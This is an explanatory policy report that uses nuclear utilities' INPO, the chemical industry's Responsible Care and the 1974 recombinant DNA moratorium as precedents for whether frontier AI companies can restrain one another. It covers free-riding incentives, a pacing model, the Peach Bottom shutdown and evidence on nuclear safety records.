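# Industry self-regulation as a precedent for restraint by AI companies: nuclear power, chemicals and recombinant DNA

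## Why rival companies restrain one another, and why such agreements break down

In industry self-regulation, competing companies write rules for themselves that go beyond what the law requires and, in the more serious versions, check that everyone keeps them. A self-regulatory body is the organisation they set up and pay for to do this. The frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, are racing one another. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and within nine hours the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Can rival companies hold one another to limits, and what happened when other groups tried?

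The argument over whether rival companies can police each other draws mainly on three earlier cases. People who think they can do so usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) first. American electric utilities founded INPO after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and it sends teams to inspect its members' plants.

American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary code of safety and environmental practice, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Sceptics say the code sheltered the companies with the worst records.

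In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they understood the dangers better. Unlike the utilities and chemical companies, which promised to work more carefully, the biologists promised to stop these experiments.

### Shared fate and free-riding

Companies pay for care that the law does not require in large part because of shared fate, meaning that one company's accident harms all its rivals. Outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so they treat the two alike. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of the American chemical industry, gives several examples. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1 per cent as a group. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors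 lost more than the company that had made the mistake. When the US government could not work out which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up. The harm can spread through public trust, regulation, insurance or demand. Barnett and King therefore treat an industry's reputation as a kind of commons, like a fishery, which any one member can spoil for the rest.

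The trouble with a commons is that members can free-ride, enjoying the good name that others' care earns while avoiding the expense of taking care themselves. In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that voluntary restraint should hardly ever last, because a member that cheats keeps all of the gain and bears only a fraction of the damage. Barnett and King counter with the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found users of fisheries, forests and aquifers who had managed to govern themselves. Andrew King adds in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia lowered their own catch limits and made more money for less work.

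But Ostrom's finding held only where people could negotiate common rules, see who was following them and enforce them. Whether an industry can do this is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement about AI companies is over whether they can.

### When a company breaks the rule

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose that several companies have agreed on a safety rule. One of them will break it if

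G > (d × L) + (q × S)

G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. On the other side, d is how much breaking it raises the chance of an industry-wide disaster, and L is what the company itself would lose in that disaster, so d × L is the company's own expected loss from shared fate. The chance of being caught is q, and S is the sanction, which can be any penalty the self-regulatory body can impose on a member that breaks its rules, from embarrassment before peers to loss of insurance or of the right to trade.

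In this example, which uses invented figures, five companies are subject to a rule that initially carries no sanction. Breaking it gains a company $500 million, but each breach adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $20 billion. A company that breaks the rule on its own expects to lose $200 million (1 per cent of $20 billion). It comes out $300 million ahead, so it breaks the rule. The other four companies also expect to lose $200 million each, but the first company does not bear that $800 million.

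The same calculation applies to all five companies. If they all break the rule, the chance of a disaster rises by 5 percentage points, and each company gains $500 million but takes on an expected loss of $1 billion. The table shows how one company's expected result depends on what the others do.

| | The company keeps the rule | The company breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The other four keep it | $0 | +$300 million |
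| The other four break it | −$800 million | −$500 million |

In either row, the company does $300 million better by breaking the rule, but if all five break it, they end up $500 million worse off than if they had all kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI race in July.

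An expected penalty of at least $300 million closes the gap. That means a penalty of at least $600 million if the body catches half of all breaches, or $3 billion if it catches one in ten. Shared fate alone could also close the gap, but only if a disaster would cost each company at least $50 billion, or if a breach added at least 2.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

### Where the sanction goes missing

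Agreements often fail because q × S turns out to be smaller than expected. King lists a direct way to sanction members as the first condition for a scheme that works, and clear, impartial checking as the second. Competitors find it hard to provide either. Barnett and King point out that antitrust law, which exists to stop rivals from colluding against customers or each other, often forbids an industry body from controlling and punishing its members.

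Members can also leave. If membership is worth $200 million to a company, the body cannot in practice fine it $600 million, because the company would resign instead. Michael Lenox, in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, describes how free-riding and opportunism can lead firms to quit such schemes until the schemes collapse.

Voluntary schemes also suffer from adverse selection, meaning they tend to attract the companies with the most to hide. Membership improves a company's reputation, which helps most when outsiders already have reason to distrust it. If nobody inspects or expels members, a careless company can get this benefit just by paying the subscription. Barnett and King list four conditions for membership to be a reliable signal: joining must be too burdensome for poor performers, good performers must want to join, someone credible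 (usually an outside auditor) must certify compliance, and customers or regulators must be able to treat members and non-members differently. These conditions are hard to meet, and a scheme that meets only some of them may still look respectable to outsiders.

A state backstop is a government agency that can compel a company when the self-regulatory body cannot. A company can resign from the body to avoid a sanction that would hurt it, but it is still subject to the law. The agency can also compel companies that never joined. King observes that effective programmes tend to rely on outside pressure of this kind, from the threat of government regulation or from pressure groups.

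The main disputes about AI companies are disputes about the size of L, q and S, and of G. On L, everything depends on how far the public and the authorities would blame the whole industry for one company's disaster, and on how much of the damage a company would actually feel. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists reasons why companies in general feel too little of it. A firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and it may count on a government rescue. Trout also finds overconfidence common in the young AI industry, and an overconfident founder will put d too low. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, so there is a commercial interest here, though the points about limited assets and rescues are standard economics.)

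A passage by Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), hints at the size of G. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks is a large sacrifice, the gain from breaking a rule that delays training must be large too. But Anthropic accepted the delay without any agreement requiring it.

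The remaining terms, q and S, depend on whether competitors could observe the work in each other's laboratories and whether they would dare to punish any breaches they saw.

### Practice and pace

Rules that companies agree on can restrain practice or pace. A restraint on practice governs how companies do their work, such as how they train, test or secure a model. A restraint on pace governs whether or how fast the work goes ahead, as a moratorium does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for both common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but evidence for the first is easily mistaken for evidence for the second. Of the three precedents in this report, only the biologists' moratorium restrained pace, while INPO and Responsible Care concern practice.

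The pace of AI development matters because AI systems may soon do much of the work of building their successors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Careful testing protects less if a more capable system arrives before testers have finished with the last one.

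A limit on pace changes both the gain from breaking an agreement and the penalty for doing so. A company that breaks a testing rule saves money, while one that breaks a pause gains a lead over its rivals, which is largest when all the others keep the agreement. However, the others can penalize the company without a committee by speeding up too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when that threat is enough. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to advance, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, there is a risk at every moment of a disaster that would permanently end both companies'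 profits, and this risk can grow as the company moves further above it. A company's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

The result depends on how dangerous it is to race, which Fudenberg and Koh condense into one number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to the safe pace for ever. Either of them can do better by racing, whatever the other does.
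- Above (1 − g)α, the safe pace is stable, in the sense that neither company gains by departing from it alone. Constant racing is not stable, since even a company whose rival never slows down would gain by easing off for a while.
- In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and which of them the companies end up with depends on what each expects of the other.

In one worked example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both companies would earn more if both paced. But if a company is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows, it earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing on, and 0.3396 by easing off until the rival catches up and then resuming. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

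In the table's prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cheating even when it is certain that the other four will comply. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a company would prefer to hold back if it trusted its rival to hold back for as long as it did, but it lacks that trust. A prisoner's dilemma calls for a sanction from outside, whereas companies in the middle range may need little more than a reliable way to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that a company that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate risk, the agreement survives only if that delay is short.

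The model makes restraint easier by assuming that both companies know where the safety threshold lies and how quickly the danger grows beyond it. Real AI companies have no such agreed threshold. But the model also assumes that a disaster hurts the two companies only through their lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the losses to everyone else.

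The law also treats the two kinds of restraint differently. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But an agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly looks much like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Nine days after the four statements of 12 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

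Companies outside the agreement also make it harder to limit the pace of development. A Chinese laboratory gains little ground when American companies follow a testing standard that it ignores, but it catches up if it keeps working through an American pause. Amodei accepts that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says, in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

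## The case that rivals can police each other: nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a mid-1990s book about American nuclear power after Three Mile Island, makes the fullest case that competitors can police one another. Rees argues that the utilities transformed safety at their plants, and did so to a surprising extent by regulating themselves through INPO. Wolak and Taylor reached a similar view when they compared how the nuclear and financial sectors manage risk. They credit INPO with monitoring companies comprehensively and giving them strong incentives to be careful.

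### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread their instruments and believed the system held too much water, so they throttled the emergency pumps that were refilling it, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after a valve of the same kind stuck open, but they noticed in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

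James Ellis, a later head of INPO, testified in 2010 that the accident had exposed weaknesses in operating standards, training, emergency response and the sharing of experience between companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had told the industry much the same. It called for stricter federal rules and for the companies to set and police their own standards of excellence. The companies founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts this history. It was written by the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which wanted oil companies to create a similar organization.

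The utilities had a selfish reason to act quickly. Officials told Rees that before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they could see that one badly run plant might turn the public and the authorities against all of them. The book's title refers to this dependence on one another, and Rees describes the utilities as uniting against the unsafe companies in their own ranks.

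Rees calls the result communitarian regulation. It combines an "industrial morality", a common understanding of what a responsible operator or manager does, with "communal pressure" from colleagues on anyone who falls short. On this view, executives care a good deal about their peers' opinion, and over time their companies come to hold the standards as their own. INPO accordingly asks for excellence rather than compliance with the legal minimum. It also avoids checklists, because it thinks they teach people to tick boxes.

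### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO's main tool is peer evaluation, inspection by a team that includes experienced staff from other companies in the industry. In 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, a team evaluated each site every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a typical team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came for that one visit from companies other than the plant's owner. The borrowed staff took better methods back to their own companies. Ellis estimated that about 13,000 people had served on these reviews by then.

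Each utility pays INPO according to the number of reactors it owns. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million a reactor. INPO could match industry salaries, which government inspectorates seldom can. In slides for a talk, Ellis attributed INPO's success to a chief executive from outside the industry, technical staff who had done the job well, and a board willing to criticise its peers. The board consists of utility executives, so the people INPO judges also oversee it.

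An evaluation takes five to six weeks. The team studies data from the plant for two weeks, spends two weeks on site and then writes its report. It may need another week to go through the report with INPO's president. The team looks at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and at whether the plant's staff find and correct their own mistakes. It also puts crews through simulator exercises and tries to watch a start-up or shutdown.

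INPO's working papers are normally secret, but a set from the 1980s is public because the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company sent it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down (Austin 1988). The papers concern Peach Bottom, the company's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. INPO evaluators watched shift changes there in December 1985, and one control room supervisor who had just taken over told them that a pump was out of service when it was not. The evaluators judged what they saw against broad objectives, such as that operators should work in a way that achieves safe and reliable operation. For each shortfall, they wrote a finding, the evidence for it and a recommendation.

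The team presents its findings at an exit meeting with the utility's chief executive. At Peach Bottom, INPO's president also asked to discuss the overall rating privately with the company's two top executives. The company must then answer each recommendation in writing. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and in 1987 INPO defined them roughly as follows.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent overall, with no significant weaknesses |
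| 2 | Exemplary overall; excellent in many areas, with no significant weaknesses |
| 3 | In keeping with the high standards that nuclear power requires, but with a number of areas to improve and perhaps a few significant weaknesses |
| 4 | Generally in keeping with those standards, but with a wide range of areas to improve and significant weaknesses in several |
| 5 | Below the industry's standard of acceptable performance, with a measurably smaller margin of safety |

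INPO also had a board-approved procedure for asking a company to shut down a plant that was running without an adequate margin of safety.

Other chief executives see the ratings too. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room at an annual conference and showed them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO publicly congratulated by name only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former utility executive compared to an Academy Award. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and only 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4, so a poor grade stood out. Other companies might then lend staff to help the plant improve.

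In a separate check on training, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board now decides every six years whether to renew the accreditation of each utility's programmes. Five people sit on each case, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. Accreditation is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to federal regulation. The NRC reviews the accreditation process every year to confirm that it meets the intent of the NRC's rule on training.

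INPO also spreads news of near-misses, so that a lesson like the one from Davis-Besse reaches other plants. It removes the plant's name, describes what went wrong and recommends precautions. By June 1981, INPO had signed an agreement to collect operating data and feed it back. Dircks (1981) sent the text to the NRC's commissioners that month in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*.

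This works only if the other plants read the reports. In December 1983 INPO wrote to its members about a series of mistakes with control rods, which regulate the reaction in the core, and followed up with a formal report. At Peach Bottom the training coordinator put that report on the operators' monthly reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In March 1986 operators at the plant mishandled control rods. INPO's investigator found that the plant's courses covered the subject and doubted that poor training was a major cause. But none of the four operators involved had graduated from the accredited initial programme. When INPO checked again in 1987, it reopened 25 of its recommendations that Peach Bottom had marked as complete.

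Today INPO has about 300 staff and 60 people on loan, and it continuously monitors data from every plant in addition to making visits. Gallier reports that just under 70 per cent of stations are in the category that needs least attention, and that INPO aims to raise that share to 90 per cent by 2030.

### Who sees the results

An evaluation report goes to the utility, INPO's board and the utility's insurer. In the 1980s INPO numbered each copy of the package it handed over at the exit meeting and destroyed its field notes within thirty days of issuing the final report. It told Philadelphia Electric that people unfamiliar with its methods could misinterpret the details. Secrecy probably also makes plant staff more willing to talk about their mistakes.

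The drawback is that the public cannot add its own pressure. Tom Walsh, who campaigned to close the Nine Mile One reactor, complained to the NRC that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and had eliminated the public scrutiny guaranteed by law. Even a state government could struggle to obtain records. In September 1988 Pennsylvania ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release files on Peach Bottom, and the company appealed. The two sides settled five months later, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group.

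INPO shares more with the NRC. By 2010 the two were meeting four times a year, and INPO was telling the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. Their *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) provides for them to exchange experience, information and data. They now work closely enough that INPO wrote the part on how the industry maintains safety in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

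### The insurer behind INPO

An American nuclear utility that resigned from INPO to escape a bad evaluation would put its insurance at risk. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures. It covers plant damage, decontamination and the cost of power interruptions. Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019) quotes AM Best's judgment that NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities.

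NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to notify NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. No utility had left when *Changing Business as Usual* was written, and the paper says NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing cover from any company that tried.

NEIL also uses INPO's findings. As a condition of its insurance, Philadelphia Electric instructed INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation report on its reactors. By 2010 NEIL's staff were visiting INPO's office at least once a year to see the ratings, but could not take copies. Sites with top ratings paid lower premiums than those with poor ratings.

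The mutual also gives each utility a direct financial interest in how careful the others are. According to AM Best, NEIL can charge every member up to ten times its annual premium after heavy losses. A utility with a hypothetical annual premium of $5 million could owe $50 million because of an accident at a plant it does not own. In the previous section's inequality, the premiums add to S, the sanction for carelessness, and the charge after heavy losses adds to L, each company's own loss from an industry-wide disaster.

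Trout proposes compulsory insurance for AI that would work similarly. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover the few leading developers against catastrophes.

### Peach Bottom before the shutdown

*Changing Business as Usual* presents Peach Bottom as the case that made INPO's reputation within the industry. The main evidence, in Austin's file, is a twelve-page letter of 11 January 1988 from Zack Pate, INPO's president, to Robert Harrison, who chaired a special committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. Pate listed 31 events in order and attached the supporting documents.

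In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining. At the exit meeting the team told the company's two top executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront people who did poor work. Plant managers believed that their superiors might overrule them if they tried to enforce higher standards.

INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and recorded 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. It gave the plant a rating of 5. Of the 44 plants INPO had evaluated in the preceding year, only three others had done as badly.

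At the exit meeting in January 1986, the company's managers successfully challenged four or five of the items, and the discussion focused on those. Six days later, Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that even if a fifth of the 431 items were wrong, Peach Bottom would still have far more deficiencies than most plants, and that nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response, and promised not to rest until future INPO teams rated Peach Bottom among the best.

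A small team came back in April to check on progress. Its notes describe a technical adviser who crept up on the operator at the controls of a running reactor and kicked him behind the knee, making his legs buckle. Another time, the adviser threw a pad of paper at the operator on duty. Neither the shift superintendent nor the control room supervisor spoke to the adviser about it. Pate met Everett and Austin privately that month.

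By October 1986 the plant had improved in some areas, and INPO raised its rating to 4. But 23 of the team's findings repeated or continued earlier ones, compared with 25 the year before and 26 in 1984. INPO also reviewed the plant's reports of human error from the previous 22 months and blamed 20 events on inadequate guidance and supervision of the operators.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's own investigation then turned up allegations that essentially every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. When INPO eventually read the interviews, it found an account of everyone in the control room being asleep at once. Witnesses also described video games, rubber band fights and times when the control room had fewer people than the rules required.

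### Who stopped the plant

According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO's inspectors had reported employees sleeping on the job, and their concerns prompted the NRC's order. Pate's letter does not support this. Its chronology first mentions sleeping operators in the entry for the shutdown, and Pate credits other people, not INPO's inspectors, with discovering them.

In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them, and one crew kept an engineer out of the area around the controls. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management and, when that achieved nothing, went to the NRC. Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, later said the grounds for the order were pervasive inattentiveness in the control room and management's failure to correct it.

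INPO had therefore identified the underlying weakness, lax supervision, more than two years before the shutdown, but it had missed the worst result of that weakness. A team that arrives on an agreed date can inspect pumps, paperwork and training records, but the night crew is unlikely to sleep while inspectors are present. The chance of detection, q in the inequality, was high for poor maintenance and low for sleeping. The engineers found out because they worked alongside the operators every day, and their discovery mattered only because they could report it to somebody with the power to act.

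INPO's pressure had not fixed the plant's problems either. For 27 months it had used early return visits, blunt letters, private meetings and its lowest rating, a 5. The managers argued over details, drew up improvement plans and kept the plant running. *Changing Business as Usual* states that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom operated for more than a year after receiving one in January 1986. Pate's chronology records no request from INPO to close the plant, and no action by NEIL, which had been entitled to the evaluation reports since November 1984. INPO did sometimes go further with other plants, and in its first 15 years it persuaded several companies to shut plants or postpone their start-up, according to testimony reported by World Nuclear News.

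The NRC's milder measures had failed as well. Its account lists three fines in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by personnel errors, and a critical assessment in June 1986. Three Mile Island Alert also reports a $200,000 fine that month over the control rods. In November 1986 the agency's chairman met Everett privately, much as Pate had. The company kept running the plant until the NRC ordered it to stop.

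One reason for the delay may be that the NRC had left part of the job to INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC considered judging how well utilities managed their plants, but the industry resisted. In the mid-1980s the agency deferred to INPO's efforts, according to a history quoted in *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). The problem at Peach Bottom was its management, so INPO had the clearest view of it but could not order a shutdown.

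### The appeal to the board

INPO had more influence once the plant was idle. In April 1987 Everett asked it to assemble a panel to advise on the recovery, and Pate chose four managers from other utilities and one INPO official. In August the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel.

On 28 August Pate bypassed Everett and Austin and briefed a special committee of the company's board, which had the power to dismiss them. He told the directors that operators are much the same at every American plant, so the behaviour at Peach Bottom must come from the way the company was run. Yet the recovery plan treated the operators as the main problem and called for psychological assessments of them. Pate remarked that they could reasonably ask why nobody was assessing the managers. He warned that any improvements under the plan were unlikely to last.

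Austin disputed these points at a meeting with Pate in September, saying a consultant had found that the trouble was confined to the plant. The next day the consultancy's president contacted Pate to say that the trouble came from the corporate organisation, and that he had told Everett and Austin so weeks before.

INPO evaluated the idle plant that month and again gave it a 5. In the radioactive waste control room, 22 of the 23 drawings the team reviewed were out of date, some by as many as 15 revisions. At an exit meeting in October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

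### The letter of 11 January 1988

Pate's letter called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their posts, Pate pointed out, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have paid any price. The letter ended with three recommendations to the board:

- Analyse the interviews properly and write a report on them, since the company had collected seven inches of paper and drawn no written conclusions.
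- Cut back the new committees, monitors and advisers that bypassed the ordinary chain of command.
- Change the corporate culture by bringing in enough people from outside, and hold those responsible to account. Hiring a single senior outsider would not be enough.

The advice to cut back on monitors is the most surprising of these. Pate accepted that some of the extra checks were necessary, but thought that together they would make staff think top managers did not trust their own supervisors. He also thought the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators' behaviour worse. He may have been right, but without those engineers the NRC might not have learned of it at all. A rule that relies on managers' sense of responsibility gives little protection when the managers are at fault.

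The documents indicate that the company gave this letter to the NRC at INPO's request, though some later accounts hold that INPO leaked it. The letter is marked private and confidential, but in it Pate told the board that INPO was asking Everett to provide or show copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials, including the chairman. Austin forwarded it to the NRC's regional office on 29 January, with a covering letter that accepted responsibility and maintained that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". Someone may also have passed on a copy informally before then, but the file contains no evidence of this.

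Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, and Everett retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. Neither the shutdown nor the earlier fines had removed Austin or Everett, so INPO's admirers have a strong case on this point. In July three of the plant's co-owners sued Philadelphia Electric over the shutdown.

The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after a two-year shutdown. It had also proposed fining the company $1.25 million, which the NRC (1988) said was the largest penalty ever for a utility. The company estimated that the shutdown had cost it $300 million, 240 times the proposed fine. INPO could embarrass the company's executives and help push them out, but only the NRC could impose a loss on that scale.

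## How much of the nuclear safety record is due to INPO, and whether others could copy it

INPO's admirers rely less on Peach Bottom than on industry-wide figures, which improved greatly in the decades after Three Mile Island. In 1980 American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time, according to Claims Journal. By the late 2000s their capacity factor, the share of their maximum possible output that they produced, was above 90 per cent. Scrams, in which control rods slide rapidly into the core to stop the reaction, also became much rarer. They put heavy stress on the equipment. Apart from the first row, the figures in the table come from the NRC's March 2009 *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*.

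| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity in use | About 60% (1980) | Above 90% (late 2000s) |
| Unplanned scrams, all reactors | Over 500 (1985) | About 50 (2007) |
| Events with serious safety implications, per reactor | Almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) |
| Workers' total radiation dose, with 1985 as 100 | 100 | Below 20 (2007) |

INPO's own count of scrams starts earlier. The federal laboratory PNNL gives it as 7.3 per plant in 1980 for every 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year, and virtually zero in 1997. (That must be a little generous, since the NRC still counted one scram for every two reactors ten years later.)

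The gains have lasted. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* puts the median capacity factor for the three years to 2024 at just under 91 per cent. But according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's latest national report, scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and the industry is finding it hard to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level.

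Even critics accept that plants have improved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Safety Improving, but NRC Withholding Safety Data and Punishing Whistleblowers* (2015) counted 19 near misses in 2010 and 11 in 2014. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. The American Nuclear Society's magazine credits INPO with spurring the improvement, while the NRC's fact sheet lists the NRC's own reforms, such as stationing at least two inspectors at every plant, and leaves INPO out.

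### Why INPO's share is hard to measure

Every company operating or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), so INPO's effect can't be measured by comparing members with non-members. The NRC introduced its own reforms at about the same time, with closer inspection, redesigned control rooms and more training. Either INPO or these reforms could have caused whatever improved afterwards.

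David and colleagues could at least examine whether the improvement was real, and whether it would have come anyway as operators gained experience. They studied 5,349 periods of operation up to 1991, each running from a start-up to the next shutdown, at 47 plants that were in service before 1976. They estimated the risk that a running plant would have to shut down unexpectedly, allowing for how recently it had refuelled and how long its previous outage had lasted. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91.

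Experience alone does not explain this pattern well. Plants normally improve quickly when they are new and slowly after that, whereas these improved fastest as they reached their second decade. The worst plants also improved the most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, against three of the 15 with the lowest. That is what one would expect if INPO and the NRC were concentrating on the worst performers, and in the late 1980s the NRC kept several plants that it considered unsafe shut for years. (Peach Bottom was an exception. Neither of its reactors had a significantly lower risk in 1986–91 than before the accident.)

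INPO's influence is most plausible in training. The utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. Their training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of reactors rose by 66 per cent. If training made a difference, shutdowns caused by operators' mistakes should have fallen faster than those caused by broken equipment, and they did. David and colleagues' breakdown for the 47 plants implies that shutdowns from operator error fell by nearly 80 per cent, from about 49 a year before the accident to about 10 a year in 1986–91. Shutdowns from equipment failure fell by about 65 per cent, from about 290 a year to about 100. But the NRC was also demanding better training, so even this result cannot be credited to INPO alone.

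The NRC's effect is easier to study because its scrutiny varied between plants and over time. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences.

UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* describes a study by Blanco, Caro and Corbett of more than 25,000 incident records from 1985 to 1998. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to analyse systematically how accidents might happen. Operators used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each failure is and what would follow from it. Monthly incidents fell by 12 per cent on average after plants adopted the method. They fell by 27 per cent at plants that had adopted it before the NRC required it, perhaps because the benefits take years to appear.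 Some companies had therefore adopted a good practice voluntarily, and the rest adopted it after the NRC's requirement.

Economists have tended to attribute the change to the NRC. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as a natural experiment in which federal safety regulation suddenly and permanently became more intense. That is a reasonable simplification, but such a before-and-after comparison attributes anything INPO achieved to the NRC. INPO very probably helped, mainly through training and pressure on poor performers. Nobody knows how much the NRC would have achieved without it.

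### When the plants had to compete

From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Almost half of the country's 103 reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC, had warned in 1996 that competition might lead companies to cut spending until safety suffered. Wolak and Taylor, who otherwise admire the nuclear sector's record, also thought the changes had created new conflicts between safety and profit.

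The new owners kept their plants running more of the time. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it raised operating performance by 10 per cent, mainly because outages became shorter. Each extra hour of operation earned a typical plant about $120,000 in profit, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011).

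Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether this had made reactors less safe. She compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that stayed under price regulation, so that any nationwide trend would cancel out. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Her explanation is that safety incidents often lead to long shutdowns, and that the new owners lost money during a shutdown, whereas a utility might have passed the cost on to its customers.

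Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare. A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), corrects what it describes as problems in the data and methods of this research, and finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect is no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Competition seems to have done no visible harm to safety, but it probably did not improve it much.

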